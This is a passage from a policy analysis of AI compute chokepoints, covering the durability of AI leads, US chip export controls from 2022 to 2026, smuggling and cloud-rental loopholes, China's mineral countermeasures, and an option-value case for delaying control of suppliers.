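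The past three years support the view that AI leads are brief. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI advantages last months, not decades. He criticises the belief that a country should drop safety rules to win an AI race, which he calls the Regulation Sacrifice. This belief makes sense only if moving faster for a short time brings a lasting lead. He lists three supposed reasons a lead would last: leaders can afford data centres that others cannot, export controls keep the best hardware from rivals, and customers find it costly to replace a model built into their products.

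Abiri thinks knowledge spreads too fast for these barriers to hold. Researchers take what they know to new jobs, developers publish models, and thieves steal secrets. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models process). DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model in January 2025 after a training run that cost about $6 million, though Abiri accepts that developing the model probably cost much more. Egan notes that DeepSeek's model came out little more than four months after o1.

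His comparison of American and Chinese models is less convincing. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later, and on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, it fell from 24.3 to 1.6. Scores on both tests are capped at 100 per cent, so the gap had to shrink as the best models from both countries approached the top, whether or not it was shrinking on harder problems.

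Epoch's figures avoid most of this difficulty and still show a gap of months, which has never closed. A country that is always seven months ahead has a small but lasting lead, and Abiri's argument is more about the size of that lead than its persistence. He also writes about speeding up the leader, whereas a state that controls suppliers can slow down the follower. That could widen the gap even if knowledge keeps leaking, because engineers who move to Shenzhen don't bring computing power with them.

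The evidence thus only partly supports the third premise. Control of chips may preserve a lead, but nobody has yet shown that the lead grows by itself. A government that justifies a costly step now by expecting its lead to compound is betting on a change in AI research that had not happened by September 2026.

### Whether the window is closing

Even without compounding, a state may want to act now because it expects to be weaker later. Scholars of international relations call this preventive logic, and they developed it to explain why a declining power might start a war against a rising one. War harms both sides, so both have reason to strike a bargain instead. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon gave an influential explanation of why they might fail to, which he called a commitment problem. The rising state can promise to be moderate once it is strong, but nothing will make it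 keep the promise then. The declining state knows this, so it may fight rather than bargain.

Suppose two states divide something worth 100 in each of two decades. The stronger state can use force now, losing 20 but securing 80 in each decade, for a net total of 140. If it holds back, it expects only 30 in the second decade because its rival will have grown stronger. Even if the rival gave it all 100 in the first decade, its total would be only 130. The rival would have to promise it more than 30 in the second decade to make peace worthwhile, and the stronger state has no reason to believe that promise.

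If the stronger state instead expects to get 50 in the second decade, holding back could bring it as much as 150, so the two states can agree on a bargain that suits both without relying on a promise. Preventive action makes sense only when one side expects its position to weaken a lot.

For AI chips, China does not seem to be gaining much ground on the United States. Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and perhaps 1 per cent as much in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI explains this as the result of two gaps that are moving in opposite directions. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that should fall to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. Meanwhile, the amount of computing that Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory should rise from nearly 3 times Huawei's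 figure to 9 times. Eleven times nine is 99, which gives the 1 per cent. (The same sum for 2026 gives well under 1 per cent, so the higher estimate for this year presumably allows for foreign memory that Huawei already has.)

These figures give a government worried about Chinese chips little reason to rush before 2028. But the forecast assumes that present controls stay in place, and it could be wrong about engineering. Huawei is developing a way to fit more circuits on a chip by stacking them vertically, which doesn't require better lithography, and it plans its first AI chip of this kind for 2030. A government planning for the 2030s may want to settle its position on chipmaking machines before it knows whether stacking works.

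Preventive logic also fits suppliers less well than wars because taking control of a chip supplier does not disarm a rival, as winning a war can. The rival's engineers keep working, and their government has a stronger motive to pay them, so the feared shift in power may come sooner. Taking control early to protect a fading advantage makes sense only if it prolongs that advantage, as a ban on selling EUV scanners plausibly does.

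The commitment problem also affects both sides. China cannot prove that it would not use its own chip industry as a weapon in 2035, and the United States cannot prove that it would keep selling chips to China if China stopped building alternatives. Each government therefore has a reason to reduce its dependence while it can, even if it believes the other means well today. Clayton and colleagues propose a binding promise of restraint by the stronger state, which would ease China's concern about the United States but not the American concern about China.

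The chance to buy into a supplier can disappear much faster. If the US government had waited a year to buy its Intel shares at the market price, it would have paid more than four times as much for them. The government's investment may have caused some of the rise, but Intel, like Anglo-Persian in 1914, gave good terms when it was short of money. The pattern does not extend to Nvidia, whose troubles in November 2026 were about its chief executive and not its finances.

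Governments may also have the most leverage over chip buyers now. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), where Egan works, described chip production in May 2026 as a binding constraint on how fast anyone can add AI compute. New factories take years to build, but once supply catches up with demand, a ban will cost Nvidia more and hurt buyers less. This is a better argument for using licensing powers now than for owning a company, because a government can tighten licences during a shortage and relax them afterwards.

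### Keeping a rival out without taking control

The fourth premise, that a rival will take control if this state does not, has some historical support. Chinese investors bought Nexperia from the Dutch chipmaker NXP in 2017, and Wingtech later took it over. By 2025 the Dutch government was trying to take control of the firm's management away from its Chinese owner. If ministers had blocked the first sale and kept out later Chinese buyers, they would have had no Chinese owner to fight, although Beijing would still have had power over Nexperia's plant in China.

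The Dutch government needed a veto for this, which it could have used without owning or running Nexperia. Many governments have laws that let them block foreign takeovers, and a golden share gives a government much the same power over a single company. Such powers leave a supplier in private hands and cost almost nothing until someone tries to buy it. They directly address the worry that a rival will gain control. The premise supports blocking a rival in this way, but it does not follow that the government should acquire the supplier.

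A state needs a further reason to do that. It might fear that a friendly government will withhold supplies in a crisis, that its only domestic supplier will fail, or that private owners will neglect national needs. These are real concerns, and Intel's losses made the second one pressing in 2024, but all three would exist even if no rival wanted the company.

A veto over takeovers does not help if the rival uses market access or pressure on the supplier's home government instead. That government could respond by making an agreement with the other countries that host the main suppliers, in which each promises not to let an outsider dictate its exports. This would also be early action, but no state would control it alone.

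Denying a supplier's products to a rival is a separate decision, but while chips are scarce it can serve the same purpose as acquiring more of them. IFP argues that every H200 exported to China reduces American computing power by more than it increases China's. Nvidia's newer chips are more powerful and use the same manufacturing capacity as the H200. If, for example, the capacity used for 100 H200s could make newer chips with twice their total computing power, exporting the H200s would give China the computing power of 100 H200s and deprive American buyers of the equivalent of 200. IFP notes that Nvidia had made 250,000 H200s for China before it reportedly moved capacity to its newest chips to meet American demand.

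The argument depends on the shortage of manufacturing capacity. If factories had capacity to spare, refusing to sell a chip to China would leave American buyers with no more compute than before. The argument also depends on the freed capacity going to domestic customers, which export licences alone cannot ensure, since Nvidia might sell the newer chips in Europe or the Gulf.

Some people who want the United States to move first would have it sell more chips abroad. Egan recommends keeping the most powerful data centres in the United States and its closest allies while supplying other countries with somewhat less. Her model is the May 2025 agreement with the United Arab Emirates, which allows the import of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Countries that build on American technology would then have less need for a Chinese alternative. This argument also relies on first-mover advantage,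 but the advantage comes from customers' habits instead of control over factories. On this view, a government should worry less about who owns the suppliers and more about whether foreign buyers trust them. Egan warns that heavy use of restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains.

### Too late or too early

Another objection is that, even if most of these premises are true, control over chip production could take effect too late. If very powerful AI arrives within about two years, a new factory will not be ready in time. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and took nearly five years to start production there. Nvidia has already published its plans for new chips up to 2028, so a government that bought a stake in the company now could do little to change them.

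If AI instead developed slowly, adding a percentage point or two a year to economic growth, companies everywhere would have time to buy or rent it, and the countries that used it best would benefit most. Ding and Dafoe's infrastructure logic leads to a similar conclusion. Similarly, countries with industries that burned oil often gained more than those that pumped it. On this view, chip production would become important too late if AI developed quickly, and wouldn't matter enough if it developed slowly.

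This dilemma leaves out the arrival dates between early and late. Powerful AI might arrive in 2030 or 2034, late enough for a decision made now to have an effect but too early for the technology to have spread evenly. Someone who thinks those years are the most likely has good reason to care about chips.

The steps a government can take also work at different speeds. A ban on chip sales would start to affect a rival's AI after one to two and a half years, since buying and installing chips takes perhaps 6 to 12 months and developing a model on them another 6 to 18. Restrictions on chipmaking machines take longer. China's foundries lost access to EUV scanners in 2019, and the damage to their most advanced production was clear by about 2023. A comparable restriction imposed now would start to limit Chinese AI in the early 2030s.

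Who owns the chips also matters, even if AI spreads slowly. A company that rents computing power abroad can lose it when the host government changes its rules, and in a conflict a state could seize any data centre on its territory. Chips from different countries are not interchangeable the way barrels of oil are, because a buyer cannot easily check whether the maker has hidden a way to disable them or spy through them. American and Chinese banks might therefore refuse chips from the other country at any price.

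These replies are enough to defend export controls on chips and machines. They are a much weaker defense of building factories or buying companies, which take the longest to have an effect and are hard for a government to adjust if its forecast is wrong. A factory begun in 2027 would probably produce little before 2031. It would help a country in a contest over AI only if the contest were still open by then and developers still wanted the chips it was designed to make.

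## What the export controls since 2022 show about keeping control

The US export controls on AI chips are the largest attempt so far to use a chokepoint in compute before any agreed rules exist. They began on 7 October 2022, and two administrations have since tightened, relaxed and rewritten them. The four years of results give some idea of how long a state can keep control of a chokepoint once it starts using it, and how its rival and allies respond.

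### Four years of rules

The October 2022 rule required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips. It also restricted equipment for Chinese factories that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, working memory at 18 nanometres and below, or flash storage with 128 or more layers. Officials would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and judge foreign-owned ones case by case. American citizens and permanent residents also needed a licence to help such factories.

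Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or machines. TSMC can therefore need an American licence to ship a chip from Taiwan to China.

Nvidia could still sell China any chip below the limits, and it slowed the connections on two of its processors to get under them. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, changed the limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, most of which took effect that November. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*.

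In December 2024, the next round of controls came with BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which changed the rules on chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. It also covered high-bandwidth memory, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. BIS added 140 companies and organisations to its trade blacklist at the same time, by the count in Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*.

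In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to control where advanced chips went worldwide. The rule sorted countries into tiers, capped exports to most of them and restricted the trained parameters of some AI models. Companies and allied governments protested. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026. Until then, companies could not be sure which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

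The Trump administration also changed its mind about individual chips. It stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, let them resume in July, and cleared the more powerful H200 in December. On 15 January 2026, a new rule replaced the presumption of refusal for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review (Federal Register, 2026). Exporters had to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from chips for American users. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of what American users had received, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples before export. As written, these conditions addressed the Institute for Progress's objection that every H200 made for China deprives American buyers of a better chip.

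Chinese companies bought few of the H200 chips that Nvidia was licensed to sell them. Nvidia said the licences, which it received in May, had not generated much interest, and H200 sales in China supplied less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Eastland reported that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s there by November, although it still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

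Chinese buyers may still have wanted the H200 despite its weak sales. ByteDance had planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips if Washington allowed it. Washington's 25 per cent charge on the revenue and Beijing's efforts to steer companies towards domestic chips may have held down sales. But a state that reopens a chokepoint evidently cannot count on getting its customers back, since the other government can also influence whether they buy.

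The reversals themselves gave buyers a reason to leave Nvidia. A Chinese company planning a data centre in early 2025 would have seen Washington ban the H20, allow it again and then clear a better chip within nine months. Even a company that much preferred Nvidia would have been wise to pay for a second supplier.

### What Chinese factories can make

China's best AI chips come from SMIC, its largest foundry, which makes Huawei's Ascend processors without EUV scanners. It uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose longer-wavelength light cannot print the finest patterns in one exposure. The factory builds up these patterns in several passes, each of which takes time and adds a chance of error. The yield, or share of chips on a wafer that work, is about 40 per cent by this method, compared with the usual 80, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are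 well-advised*.

If a wafer has room for 60 processors, 48 of them work at the usual yield and 24 at SMIC's. If a fine layer also takes SMIC three exposures instead of one, each working chip needs six times as much scanner time for that layer. China can partly compensate by buying more scanners and accepting higher costs, but continuing to shrink the circuits is harder. David Dai of Bernstein, a broker, told the paper that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their present tools.

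The 40 per cent figure comes from unnamed people in the industry, so it is a rough guide. It fits Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is also limited by its access to foreign high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024.

The Dutch refusal since 2019 to let ASML sell EUV scanners to China is the oldest of the controls and the one with the clearest effect on quality. Washington persuaded the Dutch to impose it. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a piece in the partisan newsletter amuse on X opposing the pending bill on chipmaking machines, says that a scanner bound for China contained too little American content for the United States to block the sale itself. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, American officials showed the Dutch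 an intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed.

Controls on DUV machines have worked less well. The Dutch restricted the best of them in 2023 but left most of the rest on sale. Chinese companies' share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Buyers could see which machines a later rule might cover and stocked up on them.

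### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers also use American chips that the United States meant to deny them. According to Epoch AI's figures, Chinese companies legally owned roughly 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If smuggled chips add another three percentage points, they are a small share of the world's compute but more than a third of what Chinese companies have.

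The best-known suspected case is Megaspeed, the blacklisted Singapore cloud company, which denies passing Nvidia chips to China. Most companies in Singapore did not then need an American licence to import advanced chips, so sellers largely had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was honest. On 1 December, after nearly 12 hours of closed-door questioning, Jensen Huang conceded to members of Congress that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. He maintained in writing that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. The Business Times points out that export law treats deliberately avoiding the facts as knowing them, so a seller that chose not to ask questions could still be liable.

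Renting was a simpler way round the controls, and often a legal one. The older rules mainly covered chip shipments, so a Chinese company could rent time on a machine in Malaysia without importing anything. The Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Companies now need a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips for any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

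The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. To get a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore roughly 760 H100s, close to the figure of 750 chips that The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

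That is a low threshold. Google owns the equivalent of 5 million H100s, and DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia chips to train its V3 model in 2024. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network, so a Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips at each of ten unconnected sites. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could run models it had already trained. The rule also exempts the commercial recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use to suggest products and posts.

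The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. A data centre operator needs BIS's permission to start renting American chips to Chinese customers above the limit, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators who were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and a data centre's refusal to provide this information counts as a warning sign. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of past rentals contestable, so the courts may have to decide how far back it applies.

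The controls also burden friendly countries. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips, except for shipments to qualifying companies with American headquarters. The United Arab Emirates needs them too, except for deals that involve only preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Eighteen months earlier, the United States had agreed to let the Emirates import 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. The rule also makes it harder for foundries to make advanced chips for designers that BIS has not approved. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers who lack that approval.

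American departments disagreed about how to use this power. BIS (2026) noted when announcing the rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, although export licensing is BIS's job. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and the department may still revise it.

### What the suppliers lost

The Cairo Review's essay puts the controls' cost to Nvidia, Intel, ASML, Samsung and many other chip companies at hundreds of billions of dollars, but gives no calculation. Some of those companies earned more from China after 2022 than before, at least for a time. ASML's sales there rose partly because customers feared a wider ban, so some of those purchases may have been made earlier than they otherwise would have been. In the first nine months of 2026, China still supplied 19 per cent of ASML's revenue. Applied Materials of the United States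 and Tokyo Electron of Japan depend on China even more.

To measure the loss, a study would have to estimate what each company would have sold without the controls and subtract what it sold to other buyers instead. The difference is probably small for Nvidia while chips are scarce. But a company that makes chipmaking machines may lose the sale altogether, because a factory that China does not build will not necessarily be built elsewhere.

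Opponents of tighter controls worry more about research than about this year's profits. Sales to Chinese customers help pay for the research that keeps ASML and other toolmakers ahead of would-be Chinese rivals. If those sales stopped, these companies would have less to spend on research just as their Chinese rivals gained a captive market. This is a serious argument about the 2030s, though a government could pay for some of the research itself if it thought the controls were worth keeping.

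### Three bills before Congress

Congress is trying to make the controls harder to evade and harder for a president to relax. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would treat advanced chips somewhat like weapons by letting Congress stop individual licences. The White House added provisions on Chinese access to American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

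The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have location tracking, or exporters to monitor their inventory. The Senate version would also make exporters report chips that have gone astray or been tampered with. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but days before Eastland's report, Nvidia announced that it would require many of its cloud customers abroad to use its own tracking software. Other companies worry about trust, and a group whose members include OpenAI and Google wrote to Congress in September that "merely creating the impression" of deeper government control over American technology is harmful.

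The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allied governments to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to China and, if the talks failed, make foreign companies follow American rules. According to amuse on X, the Senate version covers all immersion DUV machines, which print through a film of water to get finer detail. It allows 150 days for the talks, plus one delay of up to 90 days, and the House text allows 240 days. On either schedule, Chinese chipmakers could have about eight months to order as much equipment as they can, and their buying since 2022 suggests that they would use that time.

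None of the three bills was law on 4 December 2026. Leaders of both chambers had agreed to put them in the annual defence bill, and Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed, had just agreed too, but the leaders had not yet released the final text. The House passed its own version in July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Both chambers still have to approve the compromise, and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the compromise is likely to become law.

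People familiar with the talks told Eastland that earlier versions of the Match Act would have banned ASML and others from servicing some machines already in China, but that a late change would allow this with American permission. That could give officials more leverage, because they could threaten to withhold permission for each repair, whereas they can't threaten a ban that is already in place. The change also reduces another risk. A lithography specialist who writes under a pseudonym told Hindustan Times that machines without ASML's support would probably go to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company with ambitions in lithography, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart.

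The Dutch government strongly objects to the bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", where ASML has its headquarters, and the European Commission has also called for Congress to drop the bill. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The newsletter's main argument is that Congress would be taking away the president's room to bargain just as an ally arrives to negotiate. Its example is two ASML models that already needed American export licences. The Dutch government took over the licensing in September 2024, after updating its own rules.

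The bill could also hurt car and electronics makers. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, an older type that cars and household devices use in large numbers, and it needs DUV machines to make more of them. Supporters of the bill accept that risk because the same machines can make AI processors.

### Minerals in reply

China has also used chokepoints of its own. In August 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, another metal that chipmakers need. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington announced its new controls on memory and chipmaking tools, Beijing banned exports of both metals to the United States. In April 2025 it added licences for seven rare earths, mainly in response to Trump's tariffs. Some carmakers outside China soon had to pause production because they could not get rare-earth magnets.

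These measures won concessions. In May 2025 the United States restricted sales of chip design software to China, and in July it lifted the restriction under a trade deal that also covered rare earths. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the return of H20 sales that month to the same talks. In September, BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China responded in October with much wider rare-earth controls, which would have covered some foreign goods containing Chinese material. These controls closely imitated the American foreign direct product rule. After Trump met Xi at the end of October, each government suspended its new rule for a year. China also suspended its ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States.

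China's suspension of the October controls was due to run until 10 November 2026, and its suspension of the metals ban until 27 November. The licence requirements of 2023 and April 2025 stayed in force throughout, so Beijing could slow shipments at any time without announcing a new policy.

amuse on X treats the suspended blacklist rule as an example of what Trump can buy with a rule he is free to trade away. It is also an example of what China could buy with rare earths. But the concessions had limits. Washington gave up recent additions to its controls, while the bans on EUV scanners and on the most powerful chips survived. Minerals seem to have stopped the United States from going further in 2025 without forcing it to go back to where it was in 2022.

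China has probably weakened its threat to restrict mineral exports by acting on it. Western governments now have a reason to pay for their own refineries, and gallium is cheap to stockpile. Until those refineries are running, though, any state that tightens its control over chips has to expect disruption to its magnet supply.

### An order that cut off allies

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including those in the United States, access to its two most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones, and that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

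The reported reason for the order was the AI's ability to hack. Anthropic had said that a preview of its most advanced model found critical weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. A government might well want to keep this ability from hostile states, but the order treated a British hospital and a Chinese spy agency alike. Friendly users probably lost more than hostile ones because they had relied on the service openly.

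Anthropic sells access to models and does not make chips, so the order falls just outside the compute supply chain. It still affected the same customers, and much faster than a chip embargo would have.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to the best AI is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies. Their paper, a preprint, relies on lawyers' accounts of the order. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic machines, sharing capacity with neighbours and keeping open-weight models in reserve. They do not advise most countries to train leading models of their own, because the cost of keeping up grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a programme that costs $1 billion today would cost between $8 billion and $43 billion in three years.

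Open-weight models are a real but weaker alternative, and the strongest now come from China. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a month after the order. British and American government testers tried it on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest of them finished six or seven times in ten. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller gap. Still, an ally that wanted to avoid another sudden loss could now download a fairly capable substitute from one of America's rivals.

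The diffusion rule had already given allied governments a milder warning. Washington never enforced it, yet Egan thought it showed other countries that the United States was willing and able to control their access to AI compute. She also noted that even close allies were calling for other sources of compute. Clayton and colleagues' model predicts this response when a powerful state makes no binding promise of restraint. The June order was especially damaging in this respect because it hit countries that Washington wanted to keep as customers, and it did not affect the supply of chips in China.

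### What China would have done anyway

The Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, though critics of the export controls often credit the controls with creating it. It set up the Big Fund in 2014 and made domestic chips a target of its *Made in China 2025* plan the following year. The fund raised about half of its money in two rounds before the October 2022 rule, though the second round followed the first American restrictions on Huawei.

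Chinese toolmakers have gained ground under the controls. Bernstein estimates that their share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because Beijing was already subsidising the industry and local companies were getting better, so the overall share doesn't show how much the controls contributed. Evidence that Chinese companies gained much faster in the kinds of tools that foreigners can no longer sell than in the kinds they still can would suggest that the controls were responsible. But the Americans may have restricted the tools that Beijing was already trying hardest to replace.

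The problem is worse for AI chips, because nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls. To estimate their effect, a researcher would have to work out how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies would have bought, how much of the market Beijing would have reserved for Huawei regardless, and how much Huawei would have learned with fewer customers. The researcher would then have to estimate how the difference in compute affected AI models. The sudden ban on the H20 in 2025 is of limited use as a natural experiment because it lasted only about three months, too short for anyone to build a factory in response.

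Rough bounds suggest that the controls have very likely left China with less compute so far than it would otherwise have had. Even if Huawei would have made no AI chips without them, the controls would have added the equivalent of less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output to China's supply in 2026, plus whatever smaller Chinese designers made. Meanwhile, China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips from 2022 to mid-2026 but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, because its chips were weaker. If they had been as good as everyone else's, its share would have been close to 18 per cent. The controls do not explain the whole gap, since some of the chips were weak because Chinese companies had designed and made them. But the controls probably also kept China from buying more chips.

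### Time gained and customers lost

That result supports the view that the controls gave the United States more time. The country has held most of the world's AI compute for four years, and China's best foundry is still struggling with a process that its competitors have moved beyond. But the US lead in AI models, which the controls helped to protect, has stayed at about seven months, and Chinese developers have released strong open-weight models throughout. How useful the extra time is to a government depends on how much it values a lead of that length.

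The opposing view, that the controls sped up China's independence, is also partly right. Chinese chipmakers buy more local tools, Chinese AI companies have learned to work with Huawei's Ascend processors, and few of them returned to Nvidia when Washington offered the H200. But a data centre full of Ascend chips does less work for the same electricity than one full of Nvidia chips. The controls may well have hastened China's independence from foreign suppliers while delaying the point at which its chips match American ones.

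Much of the disagreement comes from two aims that Washington pursued in turn. One was to limit China's computing power, which the steady bans on scanners and memory helped to do and the sales of H20s and H200s undermined. The other was to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, which required Washington to be a reliable seller, and it was not. By switching between these aims, Washington let China buy some of the chips while giving it many reasons to stop buying them.

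The controls have worked best on products like EUV scanners, where there was one seller, its government agreed to the controls and the buyer had no substitute. They have worked least well on finished processors, which a trader can carry across a border and a cloud company can rent to anyone. To close those gaps, the United States has had to regulate data centres in Malaysia and Brazil and ask companies there who owns their customers. Each extension of the controls needs more cooperation from governments that did not choose the policy.

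## The argument for waiting

The US government lifted its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China after about three months and later offered China a better chip, but few Chinese companies went back to Nvidia. The case for waiting starts from the fact that governments can make such decisions quickly but can't fully reverse them.

Economists have studied the same difficulty in business investment. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Dixit and Pindyck stress that companies can seldom reverse an investment and never know for certain what it will earn. A company that invests today gives up the chance to decide later with better, though never complete, information. The value of that chance is called option value, and the company should count its loss as a cost of investing.

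Waiting makes sense if the future is uncertain, the action is hard to undo and the opportunity will still be there later. Without uncertainty, there would be nothing to learn by waiting. If the action were easy to undo, a government could act now and correct any mistake later. If the opportunity were going to disappear, waiting would amount to refusing it.

In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), the economists Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel simulated an irreversible project whose costs and benefits both fluctuate. They found that, under ordinary assumptions, it may be best to wait to invest until the benefits are twice the costs.

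### A worked example

Suppose securing control of a supplier now costs 10. Control is worth 30 if the supplier turns out to be crucial, which has a probability of 0.5, and nothing otherwise. The expected value of acting now is therefore 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

A government that waits finds out whether the supplier matters before it pays. If the supplier doesn't matter, the government saves its 10. If it does, the government tries to get control at the same price and succeeds with probability q. Waiting is worth 0.5 × q × (30 − 10), or 10q, compared with 5 for securing control early, so the government should wait only if q is above 0.5.

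That assumes a government that waits will learn for certain whether a supplier is crucial. If its later information is right only 80 per cent of the time, it will sometimes buy a useless supplier or pass up a crucial one. Waiting is then worth 7q, and q has to exceed about 0.71 for waiting to be the better choice.

The possibility of an international framework is a second reason for the government to wait. Suppose the framework arrives with probability f, is worth 12 to the government, and becomes impossible if the government acts now. Waiting is then worth 12f + (1 − f)10q. If q is 0.3, this equals 3 + 9f, so waiting is better than acting if f is above about 0.22. The table gives the threshold for other values of q.

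| Chance of still getting control later (q) | Waiting wins once the chance of a framework (f) passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

A state with no hope of getting control later should still wait if it thinks a framework is about as likely as not.

The result changes if acting early does not rule out the framework. Suppose the framework is equally likely either way, and a state that already has control also gains the full 12 from it. Acting early is then worth 5 + 12f and waiting is worth 3 + 9f, so acting early is better whatever f is. If acting early halves the chance of a framework, waiting is better only when f is above about 0.67.

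But the framework might also require the state to give up the control it had bought. Acting would then be worth 5 − 3f, and waiting would be better once f exceeded about 0.17. This threshold is lower than before because the state may pay for control it can't keep.

The example leaves out the benefits of having control during the delay. A state that would have gained such benefits should subtract them from the value of waiting.

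### Which suppliers will matter

One argument for waiting is that nobody can be sure which supplier to secure, and the history of Intel and Nvidia supports it. In 2010, a government that wanted to secure the most important American chip company would have chosen Intel. Nvidia was then known mainly for its video-game graphics chips. By 2025, Intel was weak enough to give the US government almost a tenth of its shares on favourable terms.

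But the uncertainty is much greater for some stages than for others. Google, the largest owner of AI compute, relies heavily on chips it designs itself. If more cloud companies did the same, a stake in Nvidia would lose value, but TSMC would probably make the new chips too, using ASML's scanners. A change of leader also matters less to a government if both firms are in the same country. Whether SK hynix or Samsung leads in high-bandwidth memory, South Korea has jurisdiction over most of the supply.

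Uncertainty is a good reason to wait before buying a chip designer. It is a weaker reason to delay securing control of a lithography supplier, because a second source of EUV scanners would take many years to develop and other countries would have plenty of warning.

### What a state can undo

Being able to reverse a step partly removes the reason to wait. Suppose the government in the example could recover 6 of its 10 if the supplier proved worthless. Acting would be worth 8 instead of 5, and waiting for control alone would be worth more only if q exceeded 0.8. A government can sell shares in a large listed company, though perhaps at a loss, but it can't recover its money this way from a half-built factory. Option value is therefore a stronger argument against building early than against buying shares.

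Refusing an export sale sometimes keeps options open. A Dutch minister who refuses a licence for an EUV scanner this year can grant one next year, and the customer will very likely still want the machine, but nobody can recall a scanner once it is in a factory in Shanghai. Option value therefore favours restriction here, although advocates of waiting usually use it to argue against restriction.

The argument for waiting favours selling chips to customers who could buy from another supplier. A ban on finished processors is easy to repeal, but its effects can last. A Chinese company that loses access to Nvidia's chips may rewrite its software for Huawei's, and repealing the ban would not undo that work.

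### When rivals do not wait

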